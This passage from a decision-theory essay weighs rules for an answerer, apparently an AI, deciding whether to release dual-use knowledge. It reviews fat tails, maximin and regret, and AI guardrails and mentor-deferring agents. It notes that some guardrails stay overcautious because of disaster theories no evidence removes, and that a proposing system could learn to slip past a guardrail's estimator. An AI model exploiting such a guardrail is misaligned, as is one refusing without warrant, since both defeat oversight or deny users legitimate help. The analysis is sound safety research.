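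Nordhaus also tried to measure a tail, using ten-year falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated a tail index of 4.22 for falls above roughly 15 per cent, but 2.36, with a margin of 0.75, for falls above 70 per cent. The most extreme observations all came from Liberia. Taking an index of 3, he calculated that the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which he thought higher than people's behaviour suggests. If the index has its usual meaning, the threshold for η is 3 (own calculation). Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, puts an η of 3 well within the consensus range, so Nordhaus's margin of safety is smaller than it looks. Nordhaus's data also mostly reflect wars and price shocks, and may be a poor guide to an engineered epidemic.

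Nordhaus's more useful contribution for an answerer is a test. A planner who sets building rules for the worst earthquake in 100 years can repeat the analysis for the worst in 1,000 years, then 10,000, and see whether the best rule stops changing much. In the uncapped version of the example with an index of 1.5, the average is 471 if the worst 1 in 100 disasters are left out, 540 if the worst 1 in 1,000 are, and 572 if the worst 1 in 10,000 are, so the figures are approaching 600. With an index of 1, the same three averages are 921, 1,382 and 1,842, and each further factor of ten adds about 460 (own calculation). In that case, an answerer should not present any of these figures as the expected loss.

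The most successful criticism concerns the utility function. Nordhaus points out that under power utility with η above 1, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should. Pindyck argues that an extra unit of consumption can become extremely valuable as consumption nears zero, but not infinitely so. If that value has any upper limit, its expected value is finite even when the tail is fat.

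Pindyck also shows that a fat tail need not call for more caution than a thin one if the value of an extra unit is limited. He compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for global warming, both with about a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. Without a limit and with η = 2, the average value of an extra unit is 13 under the thin tail and infinite under the fat one. If that value stops rising at 6°C of warming, the average is 11.2 under the thin tail and 9.0 under the fat one (own calculation). The thin-tailed distribution then gives the stronger case for action, because it makes moderate warming of 2 to 4°C more likely.

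Weitzman had anticipated this reply and objected that any limit is arbitrary and that the answer depends on it. Millner tests the objection with a smooth utility function whose slope at zero consumption is finite and set by a parameter ν. Raising ν from 0.001 to 1 lowers the average by a factor of about 100 million, which supports Weitzman. But the average hardly changes when ν rises above 1, and Millner considers such values perfectly reasonable. He concedes that the choice still needs an ethical justification.

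The infinity can be removed, but an answerer's decision can still depend on how much human survival is worth. With an index of 1, the uncapped power law gives a 1 in 40,000 chance of a loss larger than the world's population. We can treat this as the chance of human extinction. If extinction counts as 8 billion deaths, the average loss is about 2,320 and the break-even p is 0.11. If it counts a thousand times as much, because it also prevents all future lives, the average loss is about 202,000 and the break-even p is 0.0015 (own calculation).

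Millner argues that Weitzman and his critics avoided this issue by leaving population out of their models. In effect, they judged an outcome by the average welfare of whoever is alive. By that standard, a disaster that killed half of humanity and left the survivors as well off as before would not be a loss. Adding up everyone's welfare gives lost future lives full weight, but it lets a large enough population make up for almost any fall in the quality of life. Millner prefers to count a life as adding value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some fixed positive level, which somebody has to choose. This reduces the weight of extinction without removing it.

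### When the benefits have fat tails too

In the calculations so far, the benefit stayed at 300 and only the harm varied. But a cheap manufacturing method might also stop a future pandemic, in which case withholding it could be the catastrophic choice. Weitzman similarly asked how climate policy should compare the bad tail of warming with the bad tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

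Suppose the benefit in the benign state follows a power law with a minimum of 100 and the harm in the misusable state follows one with a minimum of 200, both with an index of 1. The expected value of the full answer is then an infinite gain minus an infinite loss. This difference is undefined, so it cannot guide the decision, whereas an infinite loss alone would favour withholding the answer.

Capping both gains and losses gives a finite expected value, but that value depends on the ratio of the caps. At p = 1/3, the full answer is worth about +46 if the caps are equal, −107 if the cap on losses is ten times the cap on gains, and +200 if the cap on gains is ten times the cap on losses (own calculation). Raising both caps by the same factor leaves these figures almost unchanged, so the sign depends on the ratio however large the caps are. An analyst who studies only the harms, or only the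 benefits, has in effect set that ratio without saying so.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Even when every average is finite, a tiny chance of an enormous outcome can determine a choice. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Bostrom later retold with Blaise Pascal as the victim. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But however small a probability he gives it, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

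Suppose an answerer is about to publish something harmless that will save 300,000 lives, and somebody claims that publication will set off a chain of events that destroys a vast future civilisation. If the answerer gives the claim a one in a billion chance, the expected loss outweighs the lives saved whenever the claimed stake is above 300 trillion lives (own calculation), which is enough to stop publication. Somebody who wants a dangerous answer can likewise claim that withholding it would do equally great harm.

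A natural defence is to assign lower probabilities to claims with higher stakes. This works if the probability falls proportionally faster than the stakes rise. If a claim about ten times as many lives always gets a tenth of the probability, each claim adds the same amount to the expected value, and the total over ever larger claims grows without limit. Here too, the expected value is finite only if the tail index is above 1.

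In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that expected value is not the only source of the problem. Suppose an answerer is certain to save 300,000 lives, and is offered a trade that multiplies its chance of success by 0.99 but lets it save vastly more lives if it succeeds. The trade looks good, and so does each further trade on the same terms. After 1,000 trades, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000 (own calculation).

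Beckstead and Thomas call an answerer reckless if it accepts every trade and concludes that the last prospect is better than the first. It gives up a certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something better. An answerer that refuses at some point is timid, because it passes up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in the risk of getting nothing. The remaining option is to approve each trade but not the whole series. This means giving up transitivity, the axiom that a ranking never runs in a circle, and an answerer without it may have no best option.

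Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of valuing uncertain prospects has at least one of three faults: recklessness, timidity or intransitivity. A reckless rule gives up a sure gain of any size for a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. A timid rule may pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. An intransitive rule can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. Expected value with no upper limit on value is reckless. The common remedies for recklessness make an answerer timid instead, so the practical question is how timid they make it.

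### Bounded utility and ignored probabilities

Bounding utility puts a fixed limit on how bad any outcome can be, and is compatible with all the axioms behind expected value. Millner credits the mathematician Karl Menger with showing in 1934 that every unbounded utility function is vulnerable to some version of the St Petersburg paradox, a coin-tossing game whose prize doubles with each toss and whose expected value is infinite.

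Suppose an answerer counts every death up to 10 million and none beyond that. Even with an index of 0.5, the average counted loss is then 2,628 deaths and the break-even p is 0.10, compared with 0.007 when the limit was everyone alive (own calculation). But the answerer would see no difference between an answer certain to kill 10 million people and one certain to kill everybody. A smoother function that gives each further death slightly less weight would avoid exact ties, but the second disaster would still count as not much worse than the first.

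Setting the limit high avoids that result but brings back much of the original problem. Millner cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky which implies that, when utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable events cannot reverse a preference between two options. He concludes that with any bound, even a huge one, the dismal theorem is no longer a problem for choosing between policies. But how improbable an event must be depends on the bound. If the worst possible loss is 8 billion lives, a 1 in 27,000 chance of it is enough to outweigh a benefit of 300,000 lives. If the worst loss is a thousand times greater, a 1 in 27 million chance is enough (own calculation).

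It is also unclear whose bound on utility should apply when an answerer serves the public. Millner constructs a population in which everyone's utility is bounded but total welfare is not, because a few extremely risk-averse people dominate the sum. Surveys of ordinary people's willingness to pay would probably miss them.

The other remedy is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Regulators often do this, and Weitzman criticised economists for doing it with climate catastrophes, where the smallest probabilities are also the least certain. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would protect an answerer from the mugger. But in the series of trades, it would make the prospect worthless at the 917th trade (own calculation), even though that trade, like each one before it, lowers the chance of success by only one hundredth of its previous value.

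Whether a risk exceeds a threshold also depends on how the answerer divides up the outcomes. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly epidemic is above the threshold. If the answerer lists 20 strains separately and gives each a 1 in 20,000 chance, all of them fall below it. Grouping outcomes by the size of the harm avoids this, but the answerer must still decide whether to group the risks of separate answers, since many negligible risks can add up to a large one.

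The most serious objection is that ignoring a probability can mean missing an improvement that has no downside. Suppose a full answer has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone alive, and changing one sentence would remove the danger without reducing the benefit. The change would save 400,000 lives on average, more than the answer's entire benefit (own calculation). An answerer that had rounded the chance down to zero would have no reason to make the change.

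## Choosing by the worst case

An answerer that trusts none of its probabilities can choose without them. Maximin, which Abraham Wald developed from 1939 onwards, picks the option whose worst payoff is least bad. In the example, the worst payoffs are −600 for the full answer, −180 for the partial answer and 0 for withholding, so maximin withholds.

The benefits do not affect this choice. If the full answer saved 300 million lives in the benign state instead of 300,000, maximin would still require withholding it. The same is true if misuse could kill only one person, or if the answerer knew that the chance of misuse was one in a billion.

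Wald borrowed the idea from game theory, imagining an opponent who sees the decision and then chooses the state that makes it turn out worst. This fits part of the answerer's problem, because people who want a weapon will study whatever it releases and look for the most harmful use. But no opponent decides whether the chemistry allows a weapon at all. Applying maximin to that question means assuming the worst without any reason to think it likely. In return, the outcome is guaranteed to be no worse than the chosen option's worst payoff, whichever listed state is true.

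Maximin also depends on the baseline in a way that expected value does not. Suppose the answerer counted deaths from any cause and added a state in which an unstoppable asteroid kills everyone. All three options would then have the same worst case, so maximin could not rank them, though expected value still could. A state in which withholding itself caused a disaster would be a bigger problem for maximin, and precautionary rules share that problem.

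### The worst case over a credible set

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a version of maximin that uses whatever the chooser knows about the probabilities. The chooser calculates each option's expected value under every probability they consider credible, then ranks the options by their lowest expected values. This is the same as the expected-value rule if only one probability is credible, and the same as Wald's maximin if every probability from 0 to 1 is.

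In the example, the expected value of both answers falls as p rises. Each one's expected value is therefore lowest at the highest p in the set, and the lower end of the range doesn't affect the choice.

| Highest p in the set | Full answer | Partial answer | Withholding | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.2 | +120 | +84 | 0 | Full answer |
| 0.4 | −60 | +18 | 0 | Partial answer |
| 0.5 | −150 | −15 | 0 | Withholding |

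*Lowest expected values in thousands of lives relative to withholding (own calculation).*

An answerer who has only the historical range of 3 to 43 per cent can use this rule but not expected value. At the worst case of 43 per cent, the full answer is worth −87 and the partial answer about +8 (own calculation), so the answerer gives the partial answer.

Under this rule, tracing missing releases can change the decision only if some of them turn out not to have led to misuse. If historians traced 17 of the 40 and found no misuse, the top of the range would fall to 26 per cent, and the full answer would narrowly become the best choice. If they found that all 17 had led to misuse, the top would stay at 43 per cent, because the worst case already assumes that every missing release led to misuse (own calculation).

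Unlike expected value, the rule also adds caution when the odds are unknown. At a known misuse rate of one in three, the answerer would give the partial answer. If it knows only that the rate is somewhere between zero and two-thirds, the partial answer is worth −70 at worst, so the answerer withholds (own calculation).

Gilboa and Schmeidler justified the rule with axioms, as von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Savage, had done for expected value. They weakened the independence axiom, so that mixing two options with a third must preserve their ranking only if the third is an option whose outcome is certain. They also assumed that someone indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. A person who meets these conditions and some more routine ones chooses as if ranking options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

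The theorem makes the common choices in Ellsberg's urn consistent: people prefer a bet on red to one on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Red wins with probability one-third, while black might win with probability 0. "Black or yellow" always wins with probability two-thirds, while "red or yellow" might win with only one-third. The worst mix of balls differs from bet to bet, so one set of probabilities can produce both preferences. But the theorem has the same gap as Savage's. It shows that a consistent chooser acts on some set, but not which set an answerer should have.

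### Between the average and the worst case

Leonid Hurwicz, another economist, suggested ranking options by a weighted average of their best and worst payoffs. The weight on the best payoff measures the chooser's optimism. With only two states, this is equivalent to picking a probability. An answerer with an optimism of 0.6 acts as if p were 0.4, and gives the partial answer (own calculation). The rule can also use a credible set, by taking the same weighted average of each option's highest and lowest expected values. For the range from 3 to 43 per cent, the answerer gives the full answer if its optimism is above 0.42 (own calculation). The evidence does not determine how optimistic the answerer should be.

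A contamination rule allows for the possibility that the best estimate is worthless. The answerer gives its estimate a weight of 1 − ε and gives the remaining ε to the worst case, in which catastrophe is certain. With an estimate of 5 per cent, it acts on a probability of 0.05 + 0.95ε. The answerer then gives the full answer if ε is below 0.22, gives the partial answer if ε is between 0.22 and 0.43, and withholds the answer above that (own calculation).

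Here the evidence can sometimes provide a value for ε. Historians could not trace 40% of past releases, and setting ε to 0.4 gives 0.43, the top of the historical range (own calculation).

Every compromise still needs a limit on how bad the worst case can be. Suppose the answerer is also unsure how fat the tail of the death-toll distribution is and cannot rule out a tail index of 1.1, which raises the average loss from 600 to 2,200. At p = 0.43, the value of the partial answer then falls from about +8 to −198, and the answerer withholds under the credible-set rule (own calculation). If the set includes an index of 1 with no cap on deaths, the answerer withholds whenever the set also includes any p above zero.

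### Plans that survive new evidence

Worst-case reasoning can lead people to abandon their own plans. Suppose a gambler has bet on "black or yellow" in Ellsberg's urn. Someone draws a ball and reveals only that it is not yellow. The gambler updates every probability in the set by Bayes' rule. The chance of black could now be anything from zero to two-thirds, and the chance of red anything from one-third to 1. Red has the better worst case, so the gambler would pay to switch to "red or yellow", the bet they had turned down. Both bets would have won if the ball had been yellow. The gambler could have foreseen all this before the draw. An answerer could likewise abandon a careful release policy at the first piece of news, even if the policy had allowed for that news.

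Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, avoids the reversal by counting what the chooser stood to gain in the cases that the evidence has ruled out. Each member of the set consists of weights for what can still happen and a fixed sum called an offset. When the gambler learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance of yellow is added to the offset, because both bets would have paid out in that case. "Black or yellow" is then worth the chance of black plus the offset, which is two-thirds for every mix of balls. "Red or yellow" is worth one-third plus the offset, which could be zero, so its worst case is one-third and the gambler keeps the original bet on "black or yellow" (own calculation).

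In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first working agent of this kind, built for simple repeated choices. It can average over some uncertainties and assume the worst about others. When it has nothing to assume the worst about, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

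### Choosing the set from the evidence

If the worst case in a set of theories determines the decision, somebody has to choose which theories to include. Two proposals for AI systems draw the set from Bayesian beliefs. A Bayesian system gives each theory of the world a prior weight, then revises it as data arrive to get a posterior weight.

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they cover more than a share β of the total weight. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of those theories, and follows the plan for which this is highest. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

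Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use a different test in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which preceded the Predictor and guardrail of 2026. They also rank the theories, but keep a theory only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Their guardrail blocks an action if the chance of harm under any remaining theory is above a ceiling C.

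Suppose an answerer has three theories about who could misuse a full answer. Under the first, with weight 0.90, only a state laboratory could, and the chance of harm is 0.001. Under the second, with weight 0.08, a skilled chemist could, and the chance is 0.05. Under the third, with weight 0.02, a competent student could, and the chance is 0.6. The second-ranked theory has 0.08/0.98, or 8.2 per cent, of the combined weight of the top two, and the third-ranked has 2 per cent of the combined weight of all three.

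| Theories kept | Cohen and Hutter's β | Bengio and colleagues' α | Highest chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---:|
| First | below 0.90 | above 0.082 | 0.001 |
| First two | 0.90 to just under 0.98 | above 0.02, up to 0.082 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.98 or more | 0.02 or less | 0.6 |

*Own calculation from invented weights.*

An α of 0.1 therefore gives a bound of 0.001, an α of 0.05 gives 0.05, and an α of 0.01 gives 0.6. The weighted average across the three theories is 0.017. With a ceiling of 0.02, a guardrail that used the average would let the answer through, and one that used α = 0.05 would block it. An answerer that used the same bound of 0.05 as its highest p in the payoff table would give the full answer. The guardrail blocks it because C does not account for benefits.

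Bengio and colleagues prove that their bound holds if α < δP(i*), where P(i*) is the prior weight of the true theory and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Under this condition, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays, the highest chance of harm under any theory in the set is never below the true chance.

The proof tracks 1/w, where w is the posterior weight of the true theory. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies 1/w by the average probability that all the theories gave to it, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it. When this ratio is averaged over the possible observations using their true probabilities, the true theory's probability cancels and leaves a sum of at most 1. So 1/w does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare such a quantity to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit.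 By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The true theory's weight therefore has at most a chance δ of ever falling below δP(i*). If it never does, its weight stays above α, and the true theory passes because the combined weight in the test cannot exceed 1.

The guarantee covers every question the answerer will ever face, so δ does not grow with the number of questions, although the small risks that C permits still add up. But α may have to be very small. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.02 and the answerer accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure, α has to be below 0.001, so a theory that is almost certainly wrong can block an answer. With the same prior, α = 0.01 leaves a chance of failure of just over 50 per cent, and with α = 0.05 there is no guarantee (own calculation).

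A simpler test works when the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its chance of harm, then takes the chance of harm under the theory with the highest product as the bound. In the example, the third theory has the highest product, 0.012, so the bound is 0.6 (own calculation). This bound becomes reliable only after enough data, and the theorem does not specify how much.

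### What caution costs in experiments

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which they call an exploding bandit. Each arm has a visible list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden list of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a one. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely, then learns from each noisy reward for up to 25 steps. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at the expected average reward of the best arm, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore also the most dangerous.

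Over 10,000 episodes with α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. Reward rose with risk at first, but began to fall at a ceiling of C = 0.1 because early deaths cut off later earnings. As α fell towards 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, even with a high ceiling, and both deaths and rewards were low. The simpler test was about as cautious, although the data were not independent.

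For middle values of α, the guardrail performed much like one that used the weighted average of all the theories. It sometimes earned less and allowed more deaths, and sometimes did better on both. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the worst-case bound to the average in that range. Even a guardrail given the true hidden list allowed many deaths at C = 0.1. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps has a 93 per cent chance of dying.

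Bengio and colleagues also looked at actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. For large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger because few theories remained in the set. When 1,024 theories have equal weight, an α of 0.1 keeps only the ten that the tie-breaking rule selects (own calculation). The theorem applies here only if α is below 1/1,024, and a 95 per cent guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005 (own calculation).

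In another simulation, Aryal and colleagues measure how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. The agent chooses between two arms, one that gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and another that does so 30 per cent of the time. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 70 per cent arm sometimes also causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about which kind of world it is in, and learns about the arms in the usual way. Regret here means how much less an agent could expect to earn than the best policy would have earned.

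| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

*Results from Aryal and colleagues for agents that always take the action they currently rate highest.*

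The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent that was badly wrong about the danger, but no better than one that was right. When almost all worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. The figures imply that it picked the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100 (own calculation).

The comparison overstates the advantage of the worst-case rule. The same figures imply that the trap goes off about once in 100 pulls. A Bayesian that put the chance of a risky world above 4 per cent would also have avoided the trap once it knew which arm gave the higher reward (own calculation). Only extreme overconfidence produced the 65 per cent catastrophe rate. An answerer might well be that overconfident, but setting a minimum probability for danger would also have prevented the failure.

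Assuming the worst can also stop an agent from learning. In another test by Aryal and colleagues, one arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism could change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, because its chance of a reward never falls below 0.4. It would do so no matter how often the first arm had done better, since an adversary might be luring it, which is sensible if there really is an adversary. The classical agents in that test were certain of a single pair of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with an even spread of beliefs would also have chosen the second arm.

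### Handing the decision to a mentor

An agent that avoids everything new never learns which new things are safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore give their agent a mentor, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action in its place. At each step the agent draws one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn under those theories. The agent defers to the mentor if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

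"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a pessimistic agent's performance eventually at least matches its mentor's, while the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads earns a reward of 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

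Their safety result is that, for any event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if nobody has told the agent about the event. The proof uses a copy of the true theory that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two, so the copy's weight remains a fixed fraction of the true theory's. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the set. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or calls the mentor.

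The required β can be very high. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and its disastrous copy has a weight of 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.99999 (own calculation). Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while first, which would give the true theory a much larger weight by the time the agent took over.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an agent that maximises expected value. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats rewards as low as −L, a large negative number, as possible. Once it is consistently getting high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and, by its own estimate, could lose a great deal. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below, and also at random times, which become less frequent. With L = 999, a 0.2 per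 cent chance of being stuck at −L forever is enough to bring in the mentor (own calculation).

The agent learns to do about as well as the best of several mentors at almost every step. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen prove how fast this happens. They also prove that the agent will not be the first to cause an event if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is an unknown constant (not the guardrail's ceiling). This guarantee does not weaken when the environment is complicated, whereas Cohen and Hutter's does.

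The two results favor opposite choices of L. A catastrophe that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of at least 10^30, even ignoring the constant. But the performance bound grows with the square of L, and even with L = 999 it is uninformative until the agent has taken more than 2 × 10^20 steps (own calculation). Real performance could be far better than the bound, but nobody has run the agent. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether a workable balance exists.

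An answerer's mentor could be a panel of reviewers. Ebtekar and Cohen require only that a mentor know one safe action, which is easier than recognising every dangerous one. Withholding might serve as that action, but an answerer whose mentor always withheld would have no precedent for releasing anything. Ebtekar and Cohen also admit that their agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, and could not achieve something new that was beyond its mentors. This is a serious drawback for an answerer whose main value lies in finding methods that no expert knows.

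### When the true theory is missing

All these guarantees assume that the true theory has some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong when it has none. Suppose a coin is fair, but the system considers only a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails. As the tosses continue, the system keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. A harm bound from such a system could fail without warning.

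Cohen and Hutter reply that the assumption is harmless because the list of theories can include every world that a computer program could simulate. But nobody can carry out the calculation with such a list. Bengio and colleagues observe that, with independent data, belief can still settle on the listed theories closest to the truth. They also hope for bounds that need only partial explanations, such as people's accounts of how a plan might go wrong.

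Aryal and colleagues consider the assumption implausible for any practical system, because the world contains the system itself and others at least as complex. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of possibilities, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Their trap experiment does not test this advantage, because every agent's list included both the safe and the risky worlds. The Bayesian agent failed because it had given one of them the wrong weight.

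### Theories that no evidence removes

Even a complete list of theories will always include one that predicts disaster. Under one possible theory, the world works as it seems to until someone releases this particular method, and then a catastrophe follows. Bengio and colleagues list this problem first among their open questions, and concede that even unlimited data may not rule out simple theories that wrongly predict harm from an action.

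Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of 0.50 and the disaster theory with 0.01. If data eventually refute every other theory, the disaster theory's weight rises to 0.01/0.51, or about 2 per cent, and stays there because the two theories have made identical predictions (own calculation). With α = 0.01, the disaster theory blocks the answer however much the answerer learns. Raising α to 0.05 excludes the disaster theory, but it also excludes any true warning with the same weight.

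This is the same kind of theory that makes Cohen and Hutter's agent safe. Their proof works because the disastrous copy stays in the set, so any adjustment of the set that keeps the protection also keeps some of the overcaution. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. If the mentor releases the method and nothing happens, the disaster theory has made a false prediction and loses its weight. But a release of hazardous knowledge can't be undone, and a weapon might appear years later, so a month without disaster is only weak evidence against the theory.

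Missing records cause a related difficulty. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about whether harm has occurred with one about whether anyone has recorded it. The two make the same predictions while the records are accurate. If the records fail, the data start to favour the second theory, and a system could come to treat unrecorded harm as no harm. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay in the set until the first failure. An answerer could then try to avoid causing that failure, but it could do little about weapons programmes that conceal their activities.

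### Computing the worst case

Nobody can yet calculate these sets for a system that answers open-ended questions. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is practical only with very simple theories, and expect it to benefit from any progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning. Ebtekar and Cohen describe an agent that no computer could run exactly, and Aryal and colleagues restrict theirs to small lists of hypotheses. The exploding bandit was also a special case, because the Bayesian calculations can be done exactly in toy settings, as Bengio says in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

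Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to estimate the weights in advance, so that a guardrail could quickly look up an estimate when a question arrives. The network would also have to find a cautious but still plausible theory, and they expect approximating the set to be much harder than estimating the weights alone. A theory with a weight of 0.001 can determine the bound, so an error too small to affect an average could change the decision. They also warn that the system proposing the actions might learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes. Training an answerer to be helpful would encourage this if it rewarded every answer that got past the guardrail.

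## Choosing by the largest regret

In 1951 Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book on decision theory and, as Dominitz and Manski recount, objected to the pessimism of looking only at worst cases. He suggested measuring how far each option's payoff in a given state falls short of the best payoff any option would give in that state. This shortfall is the option's regret, and the minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

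If the method in the example is benign, the full answer is the best choice, with a value of +300. The partial answer then has a regret of 150, and withholding has a regret of 300. If the method is misusable, withholding is the best choice, with a value of 0, so the regret of each answer equals the loss it causes.

| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if misusable | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
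| Full answer | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Partial answer | 150 | 180 | 180 |
| Withholding | 300 | 0 | 300 |

*Thousands of lives (own calculation).*

The rule selects the partial answer. Unlike maximin, which would withhold the answer entirely, it counts the 300,000 lives that the full answer could save as a loss from withholding, on the same scale as deaths from a weapon.

Regret also does not depend on the baseline. Adding the same number to every payoff in a column raises the best payoff by that number too, so the regrets stay the same. The unstoppable asteroid that left maximin unable to rank the options only adds a column of zeros to the regret table, which does not affect the choice. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a main reason for planners to prefer regret. They ran a small test with three options and two equally likely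 states, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. The lowest average that any rule could achieve without knowing the state is 0.325 (own calculation).

An answerer that trusted a single value of p would choose the same option by minimizing average regret as by maximizing expected value, because the best payoff in each state is the same whatever the answerer does. The rule differs from expected value only because it compares options by their largest regret instead of their average regret.

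### The case from public planning

The economist Charles Manski has done much to bring the rule into public policy. In *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2023), he argues that the largest regret measures how much worse a planner can do by not knowing which state is true. A largest regret of 180 means that, whichever state is true, the partial answer leads to at most 180,000 more deaths than a fully informed answerer's choice would. A small largest regret guarantees that the choice is close to the best in every listed state, which maximin does not guarantee.

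The rule also lets a planner act while experts still disagree. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) describes applying it to climate policy, where several dozen modelling groups run competing models and nobody can show which is best. Manski and two colleagues treated each credible model as possibly true and looked for the policy whose largest regret across all the models was smallest. An answerer could treat rival theories about who can build a weapon in the same way.

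Manski contrasts this with the way medicine usually handles uncertainty. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a Chinese trial added two drugs to standard care for severely ill patients. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients on the drugs had died, against 25 of the 100 on standard care alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so the investigators reported no benefit. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov calculated that, in such a trial, choosing the treatment with the better results has a far smaller largest regret than requiring statistical significance, which puts the whole burden of proof on the new treatment.

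*Optimal Publication Rules for Evidence-Based Policy* (Kitagawa and Vu, 2023) reports Tetenov's finding that a conventional test at the 5 per cent level suits a planner who weights the regret from wrongly adopting a treatment about 100 times as heavily as the regret from wrongly rejecting one. An answerer that demands proof of safety before releasing anything makes a similar choice, perhaps without noticing. In the example, a weight of 1.67 on the regret from releasing is enough to make withholding the better choice (own calculation). Minimax regret does not itself justify a weight of 1.67 or 100, though there may be other good reasons for one.

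### Whose knowledge sets the standard

The regret table compares the answerer with someone who knows whether this particular method can be misused. This standard is demanding, and relaxing it can change the decision.

Suppose the answerer accepts the historical range of 3 to 43 per cent for the misuse rate. Manski describes a version of the rule that calculates each option's average regret at every probability in the range, then picks the option whose highest average is lowest. Unlike the worst-case rule over a credible set, this version uses both ends of the range, because withholding has its highest average regret when misuse is rare. In the example, it favours the partial answer.

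In his work on medical treatment, however, Manski usually treats each possible rate as a separate state. The imagined rival then knows how often methods turn out to be misusable, but not whether any particular method is.

| Option | Rival knows whether this method is misusable | Rival knows only the misuse rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full answer | 258 | 95 |
| Partial answer | 163 | 133 |
| Withholding | 291 | 273 |

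*Largest regret for misuse rates from 3 to 43 per cent, in thousands of lives (own calculation).*

The answerer gives the full answer when its regret is measured against the less informed rival, who knows only the rate. The payoffs and the evidence are the same in both columns. This easier standard seems fair if nobody could have learned more than the rate, as when the only evidence is a historical record. If a laboratory could have tested this method before release, the standard excuses the answerer for not seeking that information.

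### Options that nobody takes

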